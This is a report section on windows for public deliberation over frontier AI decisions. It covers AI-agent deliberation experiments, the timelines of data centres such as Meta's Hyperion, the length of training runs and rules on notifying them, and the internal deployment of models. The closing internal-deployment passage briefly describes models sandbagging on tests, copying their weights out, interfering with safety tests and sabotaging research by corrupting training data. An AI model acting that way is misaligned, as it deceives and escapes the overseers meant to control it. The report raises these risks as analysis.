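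*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple system, built and tested mostly at Google DeepMind, in which an agent interviews a person about a question and then argues on that person's behalf in a discussion with other agents. Another AI system drafts the policy and revises it during the discussion. A person's agents could take part in many more discussions than the person has time for, and could deliberate over confidential information that a company could not make public. If this worked, a company could consult people's representatives before announcing anything. But people could not check what their agents had done with information they were not allowed to see, and the experiments did not involve any confidential material.

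The team began with 1,000 discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents, in which the agents represented simulated people. The agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. The researchers then had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, which was harder to agree on. In 5,947 of these discussions, an agent pulled the result closer to its person's wishes if it was instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did agents that ran on Claude rather than one of four competing models. People who knew how to instruct an agent, or had access to a better one, would therefore have more say than others. Ordinary discussions also favour confident speakers, but a good moderator can notice and interrupt them.

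In the last experiment, 746 Americans each tried three ways of dividing a budget. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. They found the agents about as fair as speaking for themselves. But some felt left out, and one complained that the agent "was steamrolled". About 80% were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

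These results are weaker evidence about citizens' assemblies than they seem, because the people who spoke for themselves were talking to four AI agents, not to other citizens. Participants split evenly when asked to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among humans, which none of them had tried in the study. Satisfaction is also a weak test of representation, because people can be content with an agent that argued badly for them. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human participation, not to replace it. Chwalisz and colleagues are more critical because they think an agent trained on someone's stated preferences takes over the work of examining those preferences, which is one of the main things a deliberation should make people do.

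### What a faster process loses

Enríquez and colleagues argue that the mental work of deliberation "cannot be compressed". They also reject AI agents as substitutes for participants, because they think people gain empathy for others only by taking part themselves. Experiments only partly support the claim that the mental work cannot go faster. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, people changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after joining the discussion and 13.9 points after an agent had represented them, a small but statistically significant difference. Taiwan's participants also changed their minds within an afternoon about disclosing algorithms.

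Short processes can change opinions, but it is less certain that they improve them. Some of the change in the budgets may have been carelessness, since everyone used all three methods and no comparison group simply answered the same question twice. In Taiwan, opinions on algorithms changed much more than knowledge scores did. Participants may have heard a good argument against disclosure, or they may have noticed that the subject was complicated and become cautious. A longer process would have given them time to ask for more evidence and find out which reaction was right.

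Chwalisz and colleagues add that participants practise skills, such as listening and tolerating conflict, that they can use again after the event. If organisers feed the transcripts to a language model and present the summary as "what you said", participants don't get to practise working out a shared position, and may no longer feel that the result is theirs. Chwalisz and colleagues also think that decisions are better when a process strengthens these skills, though they call this a hypothesis. Participants' long-term development is probably not the strongest reason for a company to delay a decision it has to make next month.

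Fast summaries tend to lose unusual views. Weinberg imagines 10,000 people commenting on a transit plan, 200 of whom worry about one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary may put their concern under a general heading, "community impact", or leave it out. Good design can reduce this bias. The Habermas Machine's first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the drafts it revised after members' criticism gave minorities somewhat more than their share. Weinberg wants independent tests of whether AI summaries preserve dissent as well as human ones do. He also wants participants to see how the software has classified their comments, so that they can object. This would make the summary more trustworthy, but participants would need several days to read it and reply, which would use up most of the time a same-day report saves.

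Landemore accepts that her worldwide consultation would reach an unrepresentative part of humanity. She also cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries, which found some models more secular or more individualist than any society. Her remedies are to report results separately for each region, to have several models debate the draft and record their disagreements, and to let human deliberation correct the text later. She points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations kept those constitutions but corrected the exclusion. That correction took a long time, though, and Landemore recommends the fast consultation because time may be short. Her reply is convincing only if the slower stages do take place.

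### Realistic process times for fast formats

The figures below combine these cases with the durations of in-person processes. They exclude the time needed to get a mandate and the time the decision-maker takes to respond.

| Format | Do participants talk to each other? | Process time |
|---|---|---|
| AI interviews with a company's users | No | about 4 weeks |
| AI agents standing in for citizens | No, their agents do | about 4 weeks, untried |
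| Online deliberative poll with a standing panel | Yes, for an afternoon | about 5 weeks, untried |
| Online deliberative poll with new participants | Yes, for an afternoon | 7 to 10 weeks |
| Online citizens' jury | Yes, over several weeks | about 12 weeks |
| Landemore's worldwide AI consultation | No | several months |
| Landemore's full plan | Yes, in its later stages | several years |

The estimated four weeks for interviews include one week to write and test the questions, one to conduct the interviews and two for people to check the summaries. Using agents would also take an estimated four weeks or so the first time, because each person still has to give an interview on the topic and somebody has to brief the agents. Neither format lets citizens discuss the topic with each other.

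Taiwan prepared an online deliberative poll in seven weeks, but an organiser without its experience would probably need closer to ten. A standing panel needs five weeks of preparation, whether it meets online or in person. An online jury would take twelve weeks, based on Taiwan's seven weeks of preparation and the five weeks that an average jury takes from first to last meeting. This is five weeks less than a quick in-person jury, provided that other organisers can prepare as fast as Taiwan did.

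## Data centre and computing commitments

An ordinary citizens' jury takes about half a year, which is longer than many training runs. Data centres take years to plan and build, neighbours can see them, and a public authority usually has to approve at least their power supply. Decisions about data centres should therefore leave the public more time to deliberate than any other decisions a frontier developer makes. But how much time people get depends on when they hear about a project, and local authorities can decide only some of what matters about it.

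### From financing to first power

The International Energy Agency estimated the capital spending of the largest technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise a further 75% in 2026. The companies can no longer cover all this spending from their own balance sheets, so they also need outside investors. Once a project is funded, the company orders chips, chooses a site, applies for permits, arranges a power supply and installs the computers. Many of these steps overlap.

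Electricity largely determines where AI data centres are built. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's growth, explains in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that distance from users hardly matters, because a model takes far longer to compute an answer than the answer takes to cross the globe.

Most of the durations below are estimates from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The European waiting times come from the IEA's *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025), and the figures for electrical equipment come from an IEA survey described in Energize's *Global grid expansion faces delays as supply chain pressures mount*.

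| Step | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of AI chips | about 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years | Epoch AI, IEA |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years | Epoch AI |
| Obtaining cables for the grid | 2–3 years | Energize |
| Obtaining a large power transformer | up to 4 years | Energize |
| Getting a grid connection in the EU | 2–10 years | IEA |
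| Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years | Epoch AI |

Permitting has no typical duration because the rules differ so much from place to place. US federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, but Louisiana's utility regulator approved three power plants for a data centre in about nine months.

Connecting to the grid is usually the slowest step in building a data centre in Europe. Developers in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin wait seven to ten years for a connection, and up to 13 in the most congested places, according to a report cited by Euronews (2026). In the United States, some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power. At least three of the seven sites in *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), Epoch AI's survey of the data centres planned for OpenAI, will burn gas on site. The IEA doubts that this always saves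 time, since gas turbines are also scarce. Where on-site generation is faster, it shortens the step that would have given the public the most time to react.

The most advanced Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, took about as long to build as these estimates suggest. Builders began clearing land on 31 May 2024, and the first of eight buildings was running by late September 2025, 16 months later. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two began running around 1 November 2026. These dates exclude planning because Epoch AI counts from the first visible work or local permit.

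### Meta's Hyperion project

The planning of Meta's Hyperion data centre, in rural northeast Louisiana, is also documented. Riegel (2025) interviewed 12 people directly involved for *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center*. The construction dates below come from Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*. The final two are projections because they fall after its last update, in September 2026. Entergy is the local electricity company.

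| Date | Step | Weeks from first public filing (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Meta meets Entergy | −41 |
| 23 April 2024 | The governor signs a non-disclosure agreement | −28 |
| 19 June 2024 | A tax rebate for data centres becomes law | −20 |
| Early November 2024 | Entergy applies to build three gas plants for an AI data centre | 0 |
| 4 December 2024 | Meta and the state announce the project | 4 |
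| 20 December 2024 | Land clearing begins | 6 |
| 20 August 2025 | The utility regulator approves the gas plants | 41 |
| October 2025 | Meta arranges up to $27 billion of outside financing | 49 |
| December 2026 | The grid can supply 1.8 gigawatts | 108 |
| January 2028 | The first phase begins operating | 165 |

First power thus comes about two years after the announcement, and the computers start work a year after that.

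Much of the important work happened before the first public filing. Meta told the governor in early February 2024 that it would not come without a tax break on its equipment. The legislature could not consider tax exemptions in that session, but it could consider rebates, so the governor's allies rewrote a rural broadband bill to include them. The bill's sponsor, Chris Turner, recalls that the speaker of the house could not tell him why. Only one member of the appropriations committee seemed to notice that the bill now subsidised AI data centres. Moneywise's *Meta got a $3.3 billion tax break* reports that local commissioners approved tax breaks in July for Laidley LLC, a Meta subsidiary.

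It is harder to say when the project became costly to stop. Meta cleared land within weeks of the announcement, and Entergy started on a substation before it had permission for the power plants, but both were small expenses for a project then priced at $10 billion. The regulator's approval in August 2025 is a better marker, because it allowed Entergy to spend about $3.2 billion on plants for a single customer. Meta's contract with Entergy runs for 15 years, roughly half the life of a gas turbine, and critics quoted in *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval for massive Meta power project* (Muller, 2025) said other customers might have to pay the remaining cost of the plants if Meta left. The regulator's consultant thought this possible but unlikely. Two months after the approval, Meta brought in the investment firm Blue Owl Capital (Fortune, 2026). Meta had also asked for zoning changes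 so that a future local council could not disrupt its plans.

### Whether there was time to deliberate

Hyperion involved at least three public decisions, each with its own window. The full windows below are probably underestimates, because they start from Meta's first documented contact with Entergy or the governor. The last three columns show whether each format was feasible and, if not, whether speed or secrecy prevented it.

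| Decision | Full window | Public window | Quick jury (17 weeks) | Ordinary jury (27 weeks) | Assembly (59 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rebate | 19 weeks | 5 weeks | Secrecy | Speed | Speed |
| Choice of site | 45 weeks | 4 weeks | Secrecy | Secrecy | Speed |
| Three gas plants | 82 weeks | 41 weeks | Within reach | Within reach | Secrecy |

The public window for the rebate opened in mid-May 2024, when the rewritten bill came before the committee, although readers of the bill would not have known the rebate was for Meta. The window for the site closed with the announcement in December.

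A citizens' jury could have influenced only the decision about the gas plants, for example by considering who should pay if Meta left early or what conditions to attach to the approval. It would have come too late to discuss whether Louisiana should compete for the data centre at all.

Organisers would also have had to start promptly. The regulator, the Louisiana Public Service Commission, originally expected to vote in October 2025. In July, Entergy and some of its opponents reported a settlement, and Entergy asked the commission to vote in August. A jury would have missed that vote if it had been due to report in September, or if its organisers had taken as long to get started as Snohomish County did.

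At a public hearing, residents and consumer groups spoke against the plan for hours, and one group asked the commission to wait until October. Muller reports that the testimony changed the mind of one commissioner, Davante Lewis, who had supported the data centre but cast the only vote against the plants. Lewis had asked why Entergy had not invited bids to show that its plants were the cheapest option. According to The Lens, Entergy said it had skipped the formal process to meet Meta's timetable. The right to a hearing is valuable, but a hearing is more like a consultation than a jury, because speakers volunteer and address only the commissioners.

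Meta has since expanded its plans to a 5-gigawatt campus costing more than $50 billion, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. Fortune had warned in February 2026 that such sites may expand too quickly for local people to notice and object in time. A jury that considered the project as first announced would have studied about a fifth of the investment now planned.

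Entergy wants seven more gas plants for the expansion. In April 2026 the commission voted 4–1 to speed up its review and decide in December, which one commissioner called enough time (Louisiana Radio Network, 2026). The 35 weeks from that vote to the decision on 16 December would be enough for an ordinary jury, but the jurors would have lacked some basic facts. In August a judge recommended making information on jobs and power demand available by subpoena, but the commission rejected this 3–1 (McEwen, 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*). In November, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that one of the first three plants was over budget. *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a request on behalf of several Louisiana groups to stop the December vote. They say the commission adopted its fast procedure without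 telling the public.

### A site built in months

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, built its first Memphis data centre, Colossus, in 122 days, after hearing that the job would take two years. That is almost exactly as long as a quick citizens' jury takes to report.

xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, took longer but was far larger. Builders began clearing land on 28 February 2025, and the first group of about 110,000 processors was running by 19 October, 33 weeks later, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The first building at Abilene took 69 weeks to open and had less than half the power. xAI built next to an existing building and put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get permission sooner. Quartz (2026) reported a target of 12 months for reaching one gigawatt, but after more than 15 months the site's computers had a supply of about 0.95 gigawatts.

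Memphis politicians were still discussing a pause a year after the first processors came online. On 6 October 2026 the city council voted 7–5 to postpone a decision on a 12-month moratorium on new data centres, according to Baxtel's *xAI*. It was the second postponement, and more than 100 residents had protested. A moratorium could still affect later projects in the city, but it would come too late to affect the decision to build Colossus 2.

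### Non-disclosure agreements

Secrecy like Louisiana's is common. Technology companies routinely ask states and utilities for non-disclosure agreements before they will negotiate, according to Capital B, and about 25 states do not reveal which companies receive data centre incentives or how much the incentives are worth.

WRKF's *Gov. Jeff Landry personally signed an NDA with Meta* (2026) reports that the nondisclosure agreement Louisiana's governor signed with Laidley covers proposed terms, financial information and the agreement's own existence. The state may disclose what public records law requires, but must first try to limit the disclosure and seek a court order against it. David Cuillier, who directs a freedom-of-information project at the University of Florida, says this is the opposite of how such laws are meant to work. Steven Procopio, who heads a nonpartisan watchdog group in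 Louisiana, thinks the agreements can serve a legitimate purpose but should be the exception.

These agreements also prevent politicians from answering their constituents. In November 2025 Abigail Whittington of Shreveport, Louisiana, asked her mayor and several state legislators about a rumoured data centre. None answered, because they had all signed agreements, according to Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026). Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that residents of Boyce, also in Louisiana, still had unanswered questions when construction was starting on a 300-acre site.

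A company may have good reason to hide its name while it negotiates, since landowners could raise their prices for a rich buyer. But a citizens' jury on land, water and power could begin without the name. It would need the size of the site, its power demand and the proposed subsidy, and the state had much of this information months before the public did. Officials could agree to keep the name secret for a limited time and publish the rest.

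Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites because of their cooling equipment, but by the time the chillers are visible, the builder has already spent a great deal of money.

### Moratoria, delays and refusals

Some local governments have responded by pausing construction, but state governments have been more hesitant. By October 2026, nearly 500 US towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). This is a small share of the country's tens of thousands of local governments, but *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved towards a pause.

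A pause lengthens the public window, and for most of these places its length is known:

- **Charlotte, North Carolina**, approved a pause of 150 days, or 21 weeks, in June 2026, as Hendersonville Lightning's *Local governments across state are pausing data centers* reports. This leaves time for a quick jury but not an ordinary one.
- **Durham County, North Carolina**, approved a pause in August 2026 that lasts through May 2027, long enough for an ordinary jury. It covers only buildings of more than 100,000 square feet, and in September residents asked for a stricter version, according to ABC11's *Durham residents call for stricter data center pause* (2026).
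- **Palm Beach County, Florida**, voted unanimously on 24 September 2026 for a one-year pause on very large AI data centres. Dorsainvil (2026), in *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*, reports that officials will use the year to study the subject and draft rules.
- **Grant County, New Mexico**, also chose one year, on 22 October 2026, after hearing from the developer of a proposed site, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Grant County commissioners approve data center moratorium* (2026).

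A year is still too short for a full assembly at the average pace, but a single local question shouldn't need one. Palm Beach's plan to write rules during the pause suits a jury well, because its members could help decide which conditions every later project must meet. If officials only wait for the anger to subside, the pause will delay construction without adding any deliberation.

Some authorities have tried to stop projects after approving them. Brennan (2026) reports in *This rural, California county approved a massive new data center* that Imperial County, California, had approved a million-square-foot data centre, but local leaders were challenging it by June 2026. Lordstown, Ohio, which has a Stargate site, banned future data centres. Construction has started on another Stargate site in Saline Township, Michigan, despite local opposition.

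The longest delays come from the grid. A de facto moratorium on new data centres in Dublin is due to last until 2028, and Amsterdam has also paused projects for lack of grid capacity. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of the data centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030. Engineers and grid operators impose these delays for technical reasons, but the public could also use the time to deliberate.

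### What a decision about compute can settle

A local decision can determine whether a data centre is built at a particular site, how large it may be, and on what terms it gets water and power. It has much less influence over the total amount of compute, because the builder can go elsewhere. The Louisiana commission brought forward its first vote after Entergy argued that delay might send Meta to another state, according to an analysts' report cited in Energy Connects' *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta's Biggest Data Center*. Whether or not Meta would have left, the possibility was enough to shorten the time for public input. Demand can also continue after a particular customer withdraws. When OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene and moved that capacity to other sites, Microsoft took over the adjacent site.

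Moving a data centre project to another country is harder than moving it within one. Epoch AI expected US AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average US generating capacity but would be about 90% of Britain's. A national government with a large grid therefore has more power than a county over how much compute is built in total, and a national citizens' assembly could address that question more meaningfully than a series of local ones. It would also take longer and need a government willing to act on the result.

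None of this determines how the computers will be used. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same data centre for experiments, for training or for running finished models. Outsiders often don't know who is using the compute. Colossus 2 was xAI's project when construction began, but Anthropic has used it too since June 2026, so a hearing in early 2025 would have examined the safety policies of only one of the relevant companies. Meta did not take part in the Louisiana proceedings on its power supply, and nobody there could ask how it would test or release its models.

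A utility regulator could not easily add such questions, since its legal powers concern electricity. It would also be asking too early, because the company may not yet have designed the models it will train there in 2028. People who want to influence a model's behaviour or release have to do so through later decisions, which usually leave less time.

Public money could narrow this gap. In April 2025 the European Commission launched its AI Continent Action Plan, which aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. The plan includes some public financing for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for training AI models. A government that helps pay for the computers can set conditions on who uses them and what those users must disclose or test. Five to seven years is long enough to hold several assemblies in succession, even at 59 weeks each. The best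 time to hold one would be before the contracts are signed, while the conditions can still be changed. The IEA expects European capacity to grow by only 70% between 2024 and 2030, partly because of the grid, so the period before signing may last longer at some sites than the Commission intended.

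## Starting a training run

Once a data centre is running, a developer can start training a model in it without a permit or a public hearing, and the public rarely learns that a run has begun.

### What a developer decides beforehand

Before a large run, a developer chooses the size of the model, the data, the training method and the amount of compute to spend. Engineers count size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common approximation connects them:

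compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of data takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to be trained on less data.

Developers decide how to divide the budget by training a series of much smaller models, measuring how the error falls as compute grows, and extending the curve to the size they plan. These curves are called scaling laws, and *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) mentions them as one way to use compute effectively. Scaling laws predict a model's average error fairly well but don't reliably predict which skills it will acquire, so a company starts the run without knowing exactly what the model will be able to do.

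A developer knows how much compute a training run will use, because it has to reserve the chips. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, notes that training takes "considerable planning", including the allocation of compute in advance. The planned compute and the number of chips determine how long the run takes. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 29 days. With a quarter of the chips, it takes nearly four months.

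### Pretraining and later training

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text and other material. It gains broad knowledge but does not yet follow instructions well. In later training, the developer shows it examples of good answers. The developer also uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for giving answers that people or other AI systems prefer and for succeeding at tasks such as programming problems. Later training largely determines how a model treats its users and what it refuses to do, and it now also accounts for much of a model's skill at reasoning and working as an agent.

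Pretraining and later training raise different questions for the public. A jury on pretraining could discuss whether the model should be built at the planned scale, or whether its data should include detailed texts on dangerous viruses. Questions about values and conduct mostly concern later training, which is where Anthropic used principles gathered from the public in its Collective Constitutional AI exercise.

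### How long runs last

Epoch AI estimates that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year across 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute at its release. Across notable models of all kinds since 2010, growth was slower, at a factor of 1.2 a year. If the faster trend has continued, frontier runs should reach the longest useful length, about nine months, around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Extrapolating back from May 2027 gives about seven and a half months, or 32 weeks, for a typical frontier run at the end of 2026, though individual runs may be far shorter.

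The nine-month limit comes from the cost of starting early. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. An early start gives it more training time, but it commits the developer to the chips and methods of that day. If L is the length of the run in years and r is the yearly rate of progress in chips and methods together, the value of the run is proportional to

L × e^(−rL)

This is greatest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make training 3 times as efficient each year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold each year. So r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. With a longer run, the developer would end up behind a rival that spent the same money but started later. Uncertainty about the rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues put the limit at 14 to 15 months.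 The limit has fallen because newer estimates of progress are higher, and it would fall again if progress sped up. If better algorithms made training 6 times as efficient each year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the formula would give 5.7 months, which is less than the 27 weeks an ordinary jury needs.

The formula also helps explain why many runs stop well short of the limit. A three-month run that ends on the same date achieves about two thirds of the best possible result and leaves the chips free for the other five and a half months. Commercial pressure also shortens runs. A defender of the argument, replying to *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post that tests Epoch AI's model, concedes that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. But the defender still expects a limit of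 about a year to hold while progress stays this fast.

The argument is weaker if a developer can improve a run after it has begun. A commenter on the forum version of *The longest training run* points out that developers regularly save a run to disk and can resume it, even with a better learning method. Epoch AI accepts that companies can add new chips midway, so it leaves growing budgets out of its main estimate. But some new ideas require a different design from the start, so a developer cannot easily apply them to a half-trained model.

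### Why the launch is hard to date

If a developer improves the same model for a year, the start date of training is unclear. The company could count from the day it reserved the chips, the first day of pretraining, or the day it began a long stretch of reinforcement learning that gave the model its most worrying skills. Each later round of training may be a small decision that nobody treats as a launch, even though the rounds together change the model a great deal.

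European and Californian rules handle this differently. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. Any later training by the same company counts as part of the same model, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). (Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original compute.) This gives regulators a clear date, but the company could later transform the model without ever reaching a second one.

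California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*). A company could therefore pretrain a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, add 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, and pass the threshold during what its staff regard as an upgrade. Developers must also publish a new report whenever they deploy a "substantially modified" version, but they decide what counts as substantial and explain their criteria in their safety frameworks.

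Training may become even more continuous. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* argues that economically useful models will probably need continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge over time. Such a model would have no final version for a jury to discuss. But the same analysis notes that longer reinforcement-learning runs slow down each research cycle, which could mean fewer and larger decisions, at least for a while.

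### Who has to be told

The EU does require notice of a large run. *Article 52* of the AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or the company knows that it will. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. A run on the 100,000 chips in the example above would pass that threshold in three days. The company will know much sooner that it will do so. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Commission expects the company to estimate the total before a large run begins and to notify if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025 to models intended for the EU market, and the Commission has been able to impose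 fines since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

None of this gives the public a chance to weigh in before training starts. Companies send their notices through a platform that keeps them confidential, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, but Article 52 sets no deadline for adding a model and protects trade secrets. The company also does not have to wait for a reply before it starts training. Citizens who saw a notice about compute would learn little about what the model is for or how the company plans to train its behaviour.

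No major US law on frontier AI now requires developers to give notice of a particular training run before it starts. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report planned training above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to set up safety governance before they began training, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The state's later law, SB 53, left out the pre-training requirements, according to the law firm ZwillGen. SB 53 applies to anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, but it requires a public report on the model only when the company deploys it.

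New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, comes nearest. The amended text from the New York State Legislature bars large developers from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company renews it every two years or when those details change. A company could start several training runs under one statement without mentioning any of them.

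The June 2026 federal order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can ask the government to assess models still under development, but it explicitly does not authorise a compulsory licence for developing a model. Congress has stronger proposals before it. The FRONTIER Act would cover any company that has begun to train a frontier model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), but that approval would come after training had finished.

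### Whether a jury could finish in time

The public window for starting a training run is usually close to zero, because outsiders tend to learn of a model when the company announces it, after the run is over. No deliberative format can finish in that window. If the run is long, the obstacle for a quick jury is secrecy, since its 17 weeks would fit within the planning and the first half of the training. An assembly takes 59 weeks, longer than even a nine-month run, so it would have to begin several months before the run starts, when the company may not have settled its plans.

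Suppose instead that the Commission published each notice two weeks after the run began. The table shows how much of the compute the company would have used by the time the report from each format was ready, if the organisers started work at once and the run proceeded at a steady pace.

| Format | Process time | Spent in a 32-week run | Spent in a 13-week run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online deliberative poll, new participants | 10 weeks | 38% | 92% |
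| Online citizens' jury | 12 weeks | 44% | Run finished |
| Quick jury | 17 weeks | 59% | Run finished |
| Ordinary jury | 27 weeks | 91% | Run finished |
| Assembly | 59 weeks | Run finished | Run finished |

Even if a company announced a training run at launch, citizens could not advise on whether to begin it. If the run was long, they could advise on whether to continue it and what to do with the model next. A three-month run would leave time only for a hurried online poll, so for anything more, the company would have to disclose its plans before the launch.

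### Stopping or changing a run midway

Engineers can pause a run without losing the work, since they save its state regularly. No company would leave its chips idle for the 17 weeks of a quick jury. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips would cost $4.8 million a day, or about $570 million over that time. The company could use the chips for experiments, for another model or for serving customers instead, so a pause would hurt it mostly by delaying the release. That delay could still do a lot of harm if competitors kept going, and a company that paused alone would have no assurance that they would stop too.

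Halfway through pretraining, a developer can still alter the remaining data or end the run early, but it cannot easily change the basic design and has no reliable way to remove what the model has already learned. The end of pretraining is a better time to wait for advice from a citizens' jury. The developer then has a saved model it can test, so jurors would have some evidence about its abilities, and most of the training that shapes its conduct has yet to happen. If the jury asked for stricter limits on medical advice, for example, the developer could still build them into the later training. If the jury wanted the model abandoned, the developer would have to discard months of computing, and it would be much less likely to agree than before the run began.

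## Using a new model inside the company

A developer's staff can start using a model before its training has finished. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used Mythos Preview during the later stages of the model's development. Developers therefore often decide whether to use a model internally while they are still deciding how to train it.

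*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits the term "internal deployment" to systems that only the company can use. Charnock and colleagues find this too narrow, because a model that customers can buy may do much more sensitive work inside the company. They count any model that does "privileged" tasks there, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Under their definition, internal deployment continues after release instead of ending that day, but outsiders know least about the period before release.

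### A decision without a date

A company that releases a model has to tell customers about it and publish documentation by a particular day. Internal use has no such deadline. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how a model can pass from experiment to something the company relies on "with no single triggering moment". A few researchers might begin by testing an unfinished version. Engineers might then use it to write code, connect it to the company's whole codebase, and later give it permission to launch experiments. Eventually it may work for hours without supervision and hand tasks to other AI systems. Each step can look like a routine request for access, so the company may never meet to decide whether to deploy the model.

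The model also keeps changing. Customers need a stable version, but staff can retrain an internal model on company data at any time, and one model can split into several variants for different jobs. Some variants are "helpful-only", meaning they comply with any request. Researchers have good reasons to use these. For example, Maheshwari and colleagues note that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to measure how much it could help people with virology protocols. But these variants are also the most useful ones for an employee with bad intentions.

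A company can set a date for its decision by creating a checkpoint, as Anthropic did with its 24-hour review before it used Mythos Preview widely inside the company. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, the review included checks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do.

### How long models stay inside

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. For GPT-5, the only known figure is that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access for three weeks before release. Maheshwari and colleagues report both figures and add that OpenAI's own testing of GPT-5 may have lasted longer. They say Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks, from late February 2026 to the announcement in April. The period would be longer if measured to a general release, which Anthropic decided against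 at that time.

Three cases from two companies are too few to establish a trend. Maheshwari and colleagues think internal periods have become shorter since GPT-4, but they say the exact length is often unknown. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives a longer typical period, of months, for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It also mentions an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition in 2025 but that the company did not plan to release for months.

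The period in which companies use new models only internally could become longer again. Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do their work may be worth more to the company if competitors cannot buy it. They expect companies to keep some advanced systems internal, possibly for as long as those systems are in use. There would then be no public announcement, which is how people usually learn that a model exists.

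### What can go wrong

Internal models often have access to systems that no customer can reach, including model weights, security controls and the software that trains the next model. Maheshwari and colleagues distinguish two dangers. A model may take harmful actions on its own initiative, such as copying its weights out of the company or interfering with safety tests, or an employee with access may misuse or steal the model, perhaps with help from a foreign government. Either could also sabotage AI research, for example by corrupting the data used to train later models, and the damage could build up for a long time before anyone noticed.

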